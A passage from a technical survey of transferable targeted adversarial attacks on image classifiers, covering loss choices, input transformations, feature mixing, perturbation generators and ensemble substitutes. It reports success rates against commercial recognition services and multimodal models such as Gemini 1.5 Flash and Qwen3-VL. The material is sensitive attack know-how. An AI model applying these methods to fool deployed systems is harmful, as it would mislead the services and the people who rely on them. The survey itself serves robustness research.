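An untargeted attack succeeds if any wrong class scores higher than the correct one, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only if the target class scores higher than every other class, including wrong classes that already resemble the image.

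Suppose the substitute and the victim both start with logits of 5 for the correct class, 4 for a similar class and 0 for the target class. On the substitute, the attack lowers the correct class's logit by 4 and raises the target's by 6. A fraction *c* of both changes carries over to the victim.

| Fraction carried over | Correct class | Similar class | Target class | Victim's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
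| 0.2 | 4.2 | 4 | 1.2 | Correct |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Similar class |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | Target class |

The victim misclassifies the input once *c* exceeds 0.25, but it outputs the target class only once *c* exceeds 0.67. Between those values, the attack succeeds only as an untargeted one.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they mapped the labels that five networks gave to images around a photograph of an anemone fish. The map was a plane with one axis along VGG-16's gradient and the other in a random perpendicular direction. The networks' boundaries around the correct class lined up well, even though their gradients were nearly perpendicular to one another. Along VGG-16's gradient, all three ResNets first switched to the same wrong label, "orange". Farther from the original image, the networks gave different labels, and even the ResNets disagreed.

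Each network predicted at most 21 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels across the plane, so no movement within the plane could produce a targeted success for the other classes. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why one-step targeted attacks usually failed even on the substitute. A single direction passes through few classes, and the target is seldom one of them.

They also mapped the region that gives the target class, using a perturbation crafted on four networks at once. The four networks' target regions lined up. ResNet-101, which they had left out, had a target region in the same place, but it was so much smaller that a perturbation can easily miss it and still lie outside the region of the correct class.

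Pushing an image farther in the same direction may not help. Along VGG-16's gradient from another image, ResNet-152 gave wrong labels in four separate ranges of distance and the correct label between them.

### When both models err, do they make the same mistake?

Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, studied which wrong label the victim outputs. They altered images that both models had classified correctly and kept the versions that the substitute misclassified. They then sorted the victim's outputs into three groups: the correct label, the *same mistake* as the substitute and a *different mistake*. The main tests used Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, a set of larger photographs that also has ten classes.

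When an example fooled a victim, the victim usually made the same mistake as the substitute. The share of examples that fooled a victim and the share that caused the same mistake had correlations above 0.99. Victims whose decision boundaries lay closer to the substitute's made the same mistake more often. But on STL-10, a one-step targeted attack with an L2 budget of 5 caused different mistakes in about 20% of cases, even between networks that shared an architecture and initial weights.

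One CIFAR-10 experiment shows where targeted attacks fail. Researchers perturbed 5,000 images toward randomly chosen classes, using ten steps of PGD on a ResNet-18 with an L2 budget of 1, and tested them on a VGG-16.

| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Substitute keeps the correct label | 414 |
| Substitute errs, victim keeps the correct label | 3,910 |
| Both err, with different labels | 250 |
| Both err, with the same label | 426 |

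In most of the failures in this test, the victim classified the image correctly. When it did err, it chose the same wrong class as the substitute 63% of the time. In the ImageNet test by Inkawhich and colleagues, the victim erred far more often, but only 2.9% of its errors were the target class. Disagreement about the wrong class therefore explains much more of the gap between untargeted and targeted success on ImageNet than in this CIFAR-10 test.

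### How much agreement would chance produce?

With *K* classes, there are *K* − 1 wrong labels for any input. If the attacker picks the target at random from these and the attack doesn't affect which wrong label the victim outputs, then on average 1/(*K* − 1) of the victim's errors will match the target. This holds even if the victim outputs some wrong labels much more often than others, because the target is equally likely to be any of them.

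Waseda and colleagues also tested a dataset with more classes, photographs of 100 aircraft variants, using an L2 budget of 5. The table compares the three datasets. For CIFAR-10 and the aircraft, a match means that the attacked model gave the same label as the substitute, even if that label was not the target class. For ImageNet, a match means that the attacked model gave the target class.

| Dataset and attack | Classes | Matching share of the victim's errors | Chance level |
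|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 10 | 63% | 11% |
| Aircraft variants, PGD | 100 | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Aircraft variants, MIM | 100 | 9.8% | 1.0% |
| ImageNet, MIM | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.1% |

The matching share falls as the number of classes grows, but it is at least about six times chance in every row. A low targeted rate on ImageNet can therefore still reflect real transfer. The models and budgets differ between rows, so the table does not isolate the effect of the number of classes.

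The same formula is a poor baseline for untargeted attacks because two models may independently mistake an image for the same similar class. Liu and colleagues found that when two networks both mislabelled an untargeted example made for VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label 13% to 40% of the time. This is far above 0.1%, but some of the agreement may come from ordinary resemblance between classes.

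As another baseline, Liu and colleagues added random noise about as large as their adversarial changes, and the five networks mislabelled between 14% and 33% of the images. General damage to the image may therefore account for some of the 80% untargeted success rate. The noise never produced the target class. The targeted attacks produced it 31 times in 2,000 attempts, whereas choosing among the wrong labels at random would have produced it about twice.

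### What disagreement means for the shared-features account

Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts that two models will make the same mistake, because the attack adds non-robust features of one class and both models respond to them. Waseda and colleagues extend this account to cases where the models make different mistakes. They suggest that an altered image can contain features of two wrong classes, and that models can weight them differently. For example, a changed photograph of a cat might contain faint features of both a dog and a frog, and one model might rely more on the dog features and the other on the frog features.

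To test this, they altered images so that one model would give class *t*₁ and another would give class *t*₂, by minimising the sum of the two losses:

$$J_{F_1}(x',t_1) + J_{F_2}(x',t_2)$$

With an L2 budget of 1 on CIFAR-10, 95.4% of the images made both a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 predict the target classes chosen for them. The team then repeated Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment on these images, using one of the two target classes as the label. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary images of new networks trained on the relabelled ones. Guessing would score 10%.

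| Label used for training | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| The class aimed at the ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| The class aimed at the VGG-16 | 10.2% | 71.0% |

The new VGG-16 learned from both sets of labels, so the images contained useful features of both classes. The new ResNet-18 learned nothing from the labels aimed at the VGG-16. This could mean that the two architectures rely on different features, which would support the explanation, or that training failed. On STL-10, a ResNet-18 trained on labels aimed at a VGG-16 reached 53.7%.

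The experiment shows that one altered image can contain features of two classes. But the researchers added both sets of features deliberately, so it does not show that ordinary attacks cause different mistakes in the same way. Waseda and colleagues leave open whether other mechanisms contribute.

The supplement to *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023) shows how one attack can affect two accurate classifiers differently. Both classifiers are linear, use the same 1,000 weak cues, and are over 99% accurate, but the first gives steadily more weight to later cues and the second to earlier ones. When an attack reverses the first 500 cues, the first classifier is still correct more than 90% of the time because those cues hold only a quarter of its total weight. The second is correct less than 10% of the time because they hold three-quarters of its weight. With more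 than two classes, a similar difference in weights could lead two models to different wrong labels.

The aircraft test suggests why targeted attacks produce less agreement between models. Untargeted examples often caused the same mistake, and when the models disagreed, they tended to predict variants from the same manufacturer. Targeted examples caused more disagreements in which the predicted variants came from different manufacturers. The supplement suggests that a targeted attack may have to use features specific to the substitute because it must reach an arbitrary class, whereas an untargeted attack can use whatever features are easiest to change, which the victim is more likely to share.

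### Choice of target and budget

A class that resembles the image should be the easiest target. In the invented example above, an attack aimed at the similar class would need a much smaller push. The results for aircraft fit this, since untargeted errors tended to stay within a manufacturer. The least likely class should be among the hardest targets, which is consistent with the low transfer rate Kurakin and colleagues found for it. Random targets include both similar and dissimilar classes.

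These studies do not measure how much the choice of target matters, because they do not compare different targets for the same images and models. Liu and colleagues used only distant targets, and Waseda and colleagues used random ones. The near absence of targeted transfer in 2016 may therefore be due to the choice of targets as well as the attack.

The effect of the budget depends on the setting. On CIFAR-10, Waseda and colleagues found that larger changes led the victim to make the same mistake as the substitute more often, while different mistakes stayed about as common or increased. On ImageNet, larger changes did not help Liu and colleagues' targeted attack. VGG-16 assigned the target class to only 1% of their images crafted on ResNet-50, at root-mean-square changes of both 23 and 31. Wang and colleagues report 80.5% for L2T between the same two architectures, with changes that cannot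 exceed 16. The target labels and trained weights differ between the two studies, but a small budget cannot have been the main obstacle for Liu and colleagues' 2016 attack, which chose directions that worked on the substitute but not on the victim.

### When the models have different labels

A substitute may not have the attacker's target class among its labels. Liu and colleagues ran into this problem with Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service with its own set of labels. They submitted 100 targeted images crafted on VGG-16 and judged the results by eye. The service returned labels unrelated to the true class for 57 of the images and labels close to the target for only two.

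Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer …?*, developed an attack for this case. It uses a *proxy class*, a class known to the substitute that the victim tends to confuse with the target:

1. Send the victim a limited number of unaltered images from each of the substitute's classes.
2. Record the victim's labels in a table, with the substitute's classes on one side and the victim's on the other.
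3. For the chosen target, find a substitute class whose images often receive that label.
4. Run a targeted attack on the substitute with this proxy as its target, and submit the result to the victim.

If the victim often labels beetles as spiders, for example, an attacker can target "beetle" on the substitute to get "spider" from the victim. The attacker needs to query the victim only for labels, and can make all the queries before crafting any adversarial example.

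The team grouped ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones, such as birds and big cats, then trained the substitutes on 15 and the victims on the other 15. In the easier of two such splits, both sides had dogs, cats and vehicles, but of different kinds. In the harder split, the substitutes had all the dogs, and the victims had all the cats and road vehicles. Even then, the matches were mostly intuitive. For example, victims tended to label trains and boats as large vehicles. A third test used substitutes trained on ImageNet and victims trained on Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene that shares only about ten classes with ImageNet.

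The attacks used two substitutes together, an L∞ budget of 16/255 and ten iterations. In all three tests, they could reliably make the victim predict several of its classes. Attacks on the substitutes' internal features tended to work better than a targeted version of MIM, which acts on the output scores. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the exact position of the substitute's decision boundaries doesn't matter when the victim has different classes, but that features common to both datasets can still transfer.

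These results support the shared-features account, because the two models never learned a common label for the target. However, the method depends on finding a proxy that the victim already associates with the target. Some targets may have no such proxy, so the results do not show that an attacker can reach every class.

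## How are targeted examples made to transfer?

Attackers make targeted examples transfer mainly by keeping them from overfitting to the substitute. An attack that only raises the substitute's score for the target class soon produces changes that work on that network and almost no other. To prevent this, researchers have changed the loss, varied the image or the network's internal features at each step, and trained separate networks to produce the perturbations.

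### Overfitting to the substitute

In *S4ST*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) measured the overfitting on 1,000 images, with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as the substitute. For each image, they listed the 100 others that a network represented most similarly. They then measured how much these lists overlapped between two networks, or between original and altered images. Unrelated lists would share about 10% of their entries by chance.

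| Lists compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Substitute and victims, original images | 42% |
| Victims, original and altered images | 32% |
| Substitute and victims, altered images | 12% |
| Substitute, original and altered images | 10% |

After the attack, the substitute's lists were no more similar to the originals than expected by chance, while the victims' lists kept much of their original order. The attack used momentum and smoothed gradients but no random changes to the image. In the paper's main test, which allowed 900 steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255, it produced the target class in only 0.8% of attempts on average across 14 victims.

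### Why the cross-entropy gradient fades

A targeted attack usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative log-probability of the target class *t*. If the substitute has logits *z*<sub>k</sub> and probabilities *p*<sub>k</sub>, the loss is

$$J = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and its derivatives with respect to the logits are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_t} = -(1-p_t), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad (k \ne t)$$

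The first derivative raises the target logit, and the others lower the rival logits. The rivals' probabilities sum to 1 − *p*<sub>t</sub>, so the whole gradient shrinks as the substitute becomes more confident in the target class. The first derivative has magnitude 0.5 when *p*<sub>t</sub> is 0.5, but only 0.01 when *p*<sub>t</sub> is 0.99.

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, removed the softmax and maximised the target logit directly:

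$$L = -z_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = -1$$

The pull toward the target class now stays constant as the substitute becomes more confident. The attack can therefore keep moving the image deeper into the substitute's region for that class, which makes the image more likely to fall in the victim's region for it too.

The shrinking gradient is probably not the whole explanation. These attacks use momentum, which rescales each new gradient, so one that merely gets smaller produces the same step, at least until rounding errors intervene. But the two losses also point in different directions, as dividing the cross-entropy gradient by 1 − *p*<sub>t</sub> makes clear:

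$$\frac{\nabla_x J}{1-p_t} = -\nabla_x z_t + \sum_{k\ne t} \frac{p_k}{1-p_t}\,\nabla_x z_k$$

The logit loss only raises the target class's logit. Cross-entropy also uses part of each step to lower the logits of the other classes that are most likely under the substitute, and these may not be the target's strongest competitors in the victim model.

Results with the C&W loss offer some support for this explanation. The loss raises the target logit at a constant rate until it reaches the required margin, but it also lowers the highest competing logit. An earlier draft of *On Success and Simplicity* reports that it did about 20% worse than the plain logit loss with a ResNet-50 substitute, and suggests that suppressing other classes makes a high target logit harder to reach.

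### The effect of more steps

Zhao, Liu and Larson tested the losses on 1,000 images from a 2017 competition, each with an assigned target class, at a budget of 16/255. Every attack also used momentum and two techniques described below, random resizing and gradient smoothing. The table gives targeted success rates with ResNet-50 as the substitute.

| Victim | Cross-entropy, 20 steps | Cross-entropy, 300 steps | Logit, 20 steps | Logit, 300 steps |
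|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 42.6% | 29.3% | 72.5% |
| VGG-16 | 17.3% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 62.7% |
| Inception v3 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 9.4% |

Earlier studies had usually stopped at 20 steps or fewer, before most of the logit loss's advantage appears. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reran the logit attack five times, and its average rates after 300 steps were within 1.5 points of all three figures in the last column.

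Stopping an attack early can reverse the ranking of two losses. Po+Trip, an earlier loss, makes the gradient grow during the attack instead of shrink. On six victims whose architectures resembled those of the substitutes, Po+Trip had a higher success rate than cross-entropy after 20 steps (56.8% against 51.6%) but a lower one after 100 (84.4% against 87.7%). Zhao, Liu and Larson suspect that its growing gradients cause the attack to overshoot.

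The best loss also depends on the target. When the target was the second most likely class for the original image, cross-entropy succeeded 89.9% of the time and the logit loss 83.8%. When the target was the least likely of the 1,000 classes, cross-entropy succeeded 25.1% of the time and the logit loss 52.8%. Cross-entropy may do better on likely targets because it pushes down the target's main rival, which may be the correct class.

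The simple logit attack also compared well with more elaborate methods. One of these, FDA, trains a small classifier for each target class at each network layer it uses. With no limit on the size of the perturbation, FDA reached the target on DenseNet-121 in 65.8% of attempts from ResNet-50. With the same number of steps, the logit attack reached it in 84.1%, and even cross-entropy reached it in 69.3%.

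### Changing the image at each step

The *diverse input* method (DI) resizes the image at random before computing each gradient. With some probability, a random transformation *T* enlarges the image and pads its edges, and the attack then takes its usual step:

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_k - s\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(T(x_k), t)\big)\big\}$$

A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions may fool the substitute at one image size and fail at another. Randomly resizing the image over many steps therefore favours patterns that work at every size used. *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Byun, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) uses a resizing probability of 0.7 and a maximum size of 330 pixels for a 299-pixel image.

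The *translation-invariant* method (TI) is meant to produce perturbations that still work when the image shifts slightly. Computing a gradient for every shifted copy would be slow, so TI approximates the average of those gradients by blurring a single gradient with a small kernel *W*, then steps along sign(*W* ∗ ∇<sub>x</sub>*J*).

Zhao, Liu and Larson found that DI alone gave substantial targeted transfer, while TI or momentum alone barely helped. They suggest that DI does better than TI because DI draws new random values at every step. Momentum stabilizes the direction of the attack but does not aim it more accurately at the target class.

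*Object-based diverse input* (ODI) varies the input more than resizing does. At each step, it paints the image onto a randomly chosen 3D object and renders the object in a random setting, so the perturbation has to remain effective when the shape and viewpoint change.

Liu, Peng and colleagues compared these and later transformations using ResNet-50, a budget of 16/255 and 900 steps. The rates are averages over 14 undefended victim models, seven convolutional networks and seven transformers.

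| Transformation | Year | Targeted success | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.8% | 1.24 |
| Admix (adds faint copies of other images) | 2021 | 2.1% | 6.27 |
| SI (dims the image by several amounts) | 2020 | 4.4% | 6.11 |
| SSA (distorts the image's frequencies) | 2022 | 19.8% | 1.43 |
| DI | 2019 | 22.4% | 1.44 |
| ODI | 2022 | 58.1% | 5.11 |
| BSR (transforms blocks of the image separately) | 2024 | 60.0% | 1.84 |
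| H-Aug (combines several transformations) | 2023 | 68.8% | 5.64 |
| S⁴ST | 2024 | 83.0% | 1.45 |

### Is the early method better than its successors?

The benchmark *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* found that DI beats similar methods published after it under equal settings. In the table, DI also beats SI, Admix and SSA, but not ODI, BSR or the later combinations. Several of DI's successors were therefore not improvements, though newer methods now perform much better than DI as originally configured.

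Much of the later progress comes from using the same idea more aggressively. Liu, Peng and colleagues raised DI's rate from 22.4% to 36.6% by adjusting its settings. When they also let the image shrink and widened the range of sizes, the rate reached 56.8%, close to ODI's.

The ranking also changes when attackers combine methods. SI is weak alone, but it improves RDI, a version of DI that always resizes the image and then restores its original dimensions. When Byun and colleagues added SI to RDI, average targeted success across nine victim models rose from 44.0% to 58.8%. The combination took almost five times as long because SI computes gradients for several copies of the image at each step.

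Random resizing may transfer well because developers usually train image classifiers on randomly resized crops to teach them to recognise objects at different sizes. Liu, Peng and colleagues argue that this training gives otherwise different networks a common tolerance that an attack can exploit. Among the simple transformations they tested, resizing had the highest average success rate, at 58.0%, followed by shearing at 48.8%.

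Their own method, S⁴ST, resizes the image in both directions and adds two further kinds of variation:

| Version | Targeted success |
|---|---|
| Resizing only | 58.2% |
| Resizing separate blocks of the image | 74.3% |
| Resizing, with random flips and colour changes | 76.8% |
| All three | 83.0% |

S⁴ST uses flips and colour changes because these overlapped least with resizing in tests on the substitute. Its settings were tuned by checking whether altered images still fooled the substitute after simple transformations, which took about two and a quarter hours and no access to a victim model. The rival methods mostly ran with their published settings, so some of S⁴ST's lead may be due to tuning. DI's improvement shows how much settings can matter.

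### Mixing in features from clean images

*Clean feature mixup* (CFM), the method of Byun and colleagues, varies what happens inside the substitute. A network can recognise the target class through many combinations of features, but an attack tends to exaggerate a few that it finds early on. If the victim happens to ignore those few, the attack fails. CFM works against this by disturbing the features while the attack runs:

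1. Pass a batch of unaltered images through the substitute once, and store their features at the deeper layers.
2. At each attack step, choose some of these layers at random, with a probability of 0.1 for each.
3. In the chosen layers, blend the features of each altered image with the stored features of an image picked at random from the batch.

If *f*<sub>i</sub> holds the current features of image *i* and *f*<sup>c</sup><sub>j</sub> the stored features of the image it drew, the blend is

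$$f_i' = (1-\alpha_i)\odot f_i + \alpha_i \odot f^c_{j}$$

Here ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and each channel of the layer gets its own random share α between 0 and 0.75. Blending in the image's own clean features pulls the prediction back towards the correct class, while blending in another image's features pulls it towards some other class. The perturbation has to move the prediction to the target class despite both.

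Byun and colleagues ran an ablation to test which parts of the method matter, using a ResNet-50 trained on slightly perturbed images as the substitute. The averages below are for the five transformers among their victim models, for which they also report results for RDI without any mixing.

| Features mixed in | Targeted success |
|---|---|
| None (RDI only) | 29.1% |
| The image's own clean features | 45.3% |
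| Features of other images under attack | 47.6% |
| Clean features of randomly drawn images | 50.7% |

Mixing in an image's own clean features alone provides three-quarters of the gain. Drawing features from the whole batch adds 5.4 points, and clean features work somewhat better than features that another attack has altered. Removing the separate share for each channel reduced the gain by only 1.8 points.

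With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the substitute, CFM combined with RDI achieved an average targeted success rate of 72.0% on nine convolutional victims, compared with 66.0% for ODI. CFM's published averages are slightly higher because they include the substitute. CFM took 3.72 seconds per image, and ODI took 9.05. On CIFAR-10, CFM raised average success on five ordinary victims from 71.5% to 98.6%.

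*Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) adds a reward for making the features of a local part of the image resemble those of the whole, so that the target's pattern does not depend on one location. The reward helped less when used with the logit loss. The target logit can grow without limit while the similarity score cannot, so the logit term eventually outweighs the reward.

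### Generators that imitate the target class

The methods so far optimise each image separately. A generative attack instead trains a network, the generator, to turn any input image into an adversarial example in one pass. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) introduced a generator called TTP, which learns from real pictures of the target class as well as from the substitute model.

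TTP tries to make the substitute respond to altered images as it responds to real images of the target class. Suppose the substitute's softmax outputs are *a*<sub>i</sub> for the *i*-th altered image and *b*<sub>i</sub> for the *i*-th real one. The main loss adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, in both directions. The sum simplifies to

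$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j}\,(a_{ij}-b_{ij})\,\log\frac{a_{ij}}{b_{ij}}$$

The first term in TTP's loss trains the altered images to match the whole pattern of outputs that a real fire engine produces, including the scores for similar vehicles, whereas ordinary cross-entropy pushes all the probability onto the target class. A second term applies the same loss to rotated, cropped and recoloured versions of the images. A third compares how similar the images in a batch are to one another, so that the altered images cluster as the real ones do. Because none of these terms needs class scores, the attack also works with features from a network trained without labels.

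TTP's best-known result is a 47.07% targeted success rate from VGG-19 to ResNet-50, with ten target classes and a budget of 16/255. For each target, Naseer and colleagues altered 450 ImageNet validation images from the other nine classes. In the same test, the best earlier generator reached 17.09%, and the best attack that optimised each image separately reached 5.4%. TTP's rate was 45.87% when the images came from all 999 other classes.

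The separate-image attacks in that comparison did not include the logit attack with 300 steps. Zhao, Liu and Larson later ran it against TTP on ten targets, with ResNet-50 as the substitute:

| Budget | Victim | TTP | Logit attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | DenseNet-121 | 79.6% | 75.9% |
| 16/255 | VGG-16 | 78.6% | 72.5% |
| 8/255 | DenseNet-121 | 37.5% | 44.5% |
| 8/255 | VGG-16 | 46.7% | 46.8% |

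TTP leads the logit attack at the larger perturbation budget but not at the smaller one, perhaps because a smaller perturbation limits how much of the target's features it can add. With several substitutes, the logit attack was ahead at both budgets. TTP's advantage may be greater when the substitute is poor. The logit attack reached only 11.2% success from VGG-16 to ResNet-50, though that test used different targets and a different version of VGG from TTP's.

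### Training against disagreement

Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, improved on TTP with a generator called M3D. They start from a bound on how often the attack misses the target class on the victim:

$$\text{error on victim} \le \text{error on substitute} + \max_{h,h'} \text{disagreement}(h,h') + \Omega$$

Here *h* and *h′* can be any two classifiers that do the original task well, and Ω is a small term that accounts for estimating the errors from a limited sample. The reasoning is that if the substitute gives the target class and the victim rarely disagrees with it on the altered images, the victim must usually give the target class too. Most attacks reduce only the first term.

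M3D estimates the second term with two substitutes, which it trains against the generator. The substitutes learn to produce outputs that differ as much as possible on the altered images, while still labelling ordinary images correctly. The generator learns to make both substitutes predict the target class and to reduce the difference between their outputs. In the same VGG-19 to ResNet-50 test, M3D reached 81.44%, compared with TTP's 47.07%.

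An ablation with ResNet-50 substitutes suggests that training two substitutes to disagree matters more than adding the second one. Averaged over four undefended victims, success was 77.6% with one fixed substitute, 80.4% with two trainable ones, and 93.6% when those two were also trained to disagree. M3D and TTP made victims misclassify images at similar rates, but the errors M3D caused were much more likely to be the target class.

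The bound does not guarantee these results, because it covers the largest disagreement between any two accurate classifiers, and M3D trains only two, both with the same architecture. A victim with a different architecture may classify an example differently from both.

### What the attacker pays for each target class

Each TTP or M3D generator can target only one class, so an attacker has to train a new one for each target. Naseer and colleagues trained each TTP generator for 20 passes through 50,000 source images, with 1,300 images of the target class. They took both sets of images from the ImageNet training set, but using paintings as the source images worked about as well.

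Training an M3D generator takes about ten hours and 50,000 images per target class, according to Liu, Peng and colleagues. Covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take more than a year on one machine. Once trained, the generator needs only one pass per image. S⁴ST needs no such training but takes 1.45 seconds per image, so in ten hours it could produce about 25,000 examples with any mixture of targets. A generator therefore saves time only if the attacker wants more than about 25,000 examples for a single class.

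### The strongest results so far

Generators no longer have the highest success rates. The current version of the S⁴ST paper, which includes tests on models released in 2025, compares the main approaches on ten target classes. All the attacks use a ResNet-50 substitute and a budget of 16/255. The averages below cover ten undefended victim models, including ConvNeXt, Inception v4, ViT and Swin.

| Attack | Five convolutional victims | Five transformers |
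|---|---|---|
| TTP | 53.6% | 26.0% |
| M3D | 80.7% | 58.7% |
| ODI | 71.3% | 44.3% |
| CFM with RDI | 87.6% | 63.2% |
| S⁴ST | 93.3% | 77.7% |

The generators may be at some disadvantage here. They do not use the full budget at every pixel, so their perturbations have a smaller L2 norm (about 19 on average for M3D, compared with 24 for S⁴ST). On the harder test with 1,000 assigned targets and 14 victims, S⁴ST averages 83.0% overall, with 92.3% on the convolutional networks and 73.8% on the transformers.

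On ViT, S⁴ST reached the target in 63.0% of attempts in that harder test, compared with 41.5% for L2T in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. But S⁴ST used three times as many steps, and the benchmark resized its images to 224 pixels, so the two figures do not show which attack is better.

Liu, Peng and colleagues also tried S⁴ST on image-recognition services from Google, Microsoft and Baidu. They altered 100 images towards each of five targets and counted a success if any returned label matched the target or a listed equivalent, such as "sign" for a street sign. The attack succeeded 69.6% of the time with one ResNet-50 as the substitute and 91.7% with several substitutes together. As a check, they submitted unaltered images to Baidu, and none received a target label.

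Four models that take both images and text, including Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL 8B, chose the target in 58.2% of tests when given six labels: the correct one, the target and four others. This is easier for the attacker than getting a model to name the target without a list to choose from, and a model that picked a wrong label at random would choose the target one time in five. However, Qwen3-VL never chose the target on unaltered images.

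Nearly all these rates depend on a budget of 16/255, and both TTP and the logit attack did much worse with half that budget and a single substitute. The perturbations that transfer also tend to contain recognisable pieces of the target class. In one S⁴ST example, a bird's crest comes to look like church windows. Zhao, Liu and Larson infer that targeted transfer relies on features people can recognise, whereas an untargeted attack can succeed with features people do not notice. If so, attackers may find it hard to make targeted perturbations both reliable and invisible.

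## Which substitutes transfer best to which victims?

A substitute usually transfers best to victims that resemble it in architecture and training. An attacker who knows neither can attack several substitutes at once. This makes it more likely that at least one resembles the victim, and steers the attack toward input changes that work on many networks.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

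In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) altered 2,000 images at a budget of 16/255, crafting untargeted examples on four small ImageNet networks and testing them on eight larger ones. Their attack, momentum integrated gradients, is a variant of MIM meant to transfer between convolutional networks and transformers. At each step, it averages the gradient over copies of the image that range from nearly black to full brightness.

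The table gives the victims' accuracy, so lower figures mean better transfer. All the networks had ordinary training.

| Substitute | Mean of seven convolutional victims | ViT-B (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 77.5% | 83.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.0% | 53.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 19.8% | 43.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 37.1% | 60.4% |
| ViT-Tiny (transformer) | 41.1% | 33.9% |

Substitutes transferred better to victims of their own kind, convolutional or transformer, but the choice of convolutional substitute also mattered. Against convolutional victims, MobileNetV2 was only slightly better than the transformer, ViT-Tiny, while EfficientNet-B0 reduced the victims' accuracy to about half of what it was under MobileNetV2's attacks. EfficientNet-B0 has 5.3 million parameters and ViT-Tiny has 5.7 million, so size does not explain the difference between them.

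Closely related networks were especially vulnerable to each other's adversarial examples. DenseNet-121's examples reduced DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8.5%, compared with an average of 27.8% for the other six convolutional victims. But examples don't always transfer best between networks that share a name. MobileNetV3 was 21.3% accurate on MobileNetV2's examples and 5.4% accurate on EfficientNet-B0's. Awad and colleagues attribute this difference to design elements that MobileNetV3 took from EfficientNet.

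In 2016, Liu and colleagues found no such family effect. ResNet-50 was 17% accurate on examples from VGG-16, and 18% and 21% accurate on examples from two other ResNets. The perturbations were large enough to fool most victims whatever the substitute, which may have hidden the effect. Transfer also depended on direction. GoogLeNet was 5% accurate on examples from VGG-16, while VGG-16 was 19% accurate on examples from GoogLeNet.

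A better attack can narrow the gap between architectures. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, untargeted BFA fooled ViT far less often than VGG-16, while OPS did well against both. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that transformers were generally better substitutes than convolutional networks for attacks that change how the substitute's gradient is computed. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) reports that an attack designed for transformers, with ViT-B as the substitute, had average success rates of 83.8% on convolutional victims and 84.7% on transformers.

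### Attacking several substitutes at once

An *ensemble attack* looks for one change that fools several substitutes. In the targeted version that Liu and colleagues introduced, the attacker averages the probabilities that the substitutes give to the target class and minimises the negative logarithm of that average. If substitute *i* has weight *w*<sub>i</sub> and gives the target class probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, the loss is

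$$J_{\text{ens}} = -\log \sum_i w_i\, p_i(x'), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The full loss also has a term for the size of the change, but the team gave it zero weight. Differentiating shows how much each substitute influences the attack:

$$\nabla J_{\text{ens}} = \sum_i \frac{w_i p_i}{\sum_j w_j p_j}\, \nabla(-\log p_i)$$

The attack therefore gives most of the weight to gradients from substitutes it has already fooled. If two equally weighted substitutes assign the target class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the first provides 99% of the weight. Many later attacks average the separate losses instead, which gives both gradients equal weight and keeps optimizing against the substitute that has not yet been fooled.

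The first-order account of transfer suggests why agreement helps. Suppose that all gradients have the same length and that any two models' gradients, including the victim's, have cosine *c*. The average of *T* substitute gradients then has the following cosine with the victim's:

$$\cos\theta_T = \frac{c\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{1+(T-1)c}}$$

Averaging cancels much of what is specific to each substitute and keeps what they share. If *c* is 0.1, the cosine rises from 0.10 with one substitute to 0.18 with four and 0.25 with sixteen. It cannot exceed √*c*, which is about 0.32 here, so each additional substitute helps less.

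Liu and colleagues used ensembles to get a large proportion of targeted examples to transfer between ImageNet networks for the first time. They also tried the method on the commercial service Clarifai, without knowing its training data or architecture. Clarifai had returned a label close to the target for only 2% of the images crafted on VGG-16. The ensemble raised this to 18%, a figure that Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) cite in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*.

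Part of an ensemble's advantage may come from happening to include a network from the victim's family. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (2020) added substitutes one at a time and found that large jumps in success usually occurred when the added network was from that family.

### How success grows with the number of substitutes

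Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, increased the ensemble from one substitute to 64. They attacked seven other ImageNet networks, using 100 images, five target classes and a budget of 8/255. The targeted success rate followed

$$\text{success rate} = a \log T + b$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the victim and the target class. Each doubling of the ensemble therefore added about the same number of percentage points. On three of the victims, their best algorithm reached two of the target classes in 58% to 79% of attempts, at half the budget of most targeted attacks.

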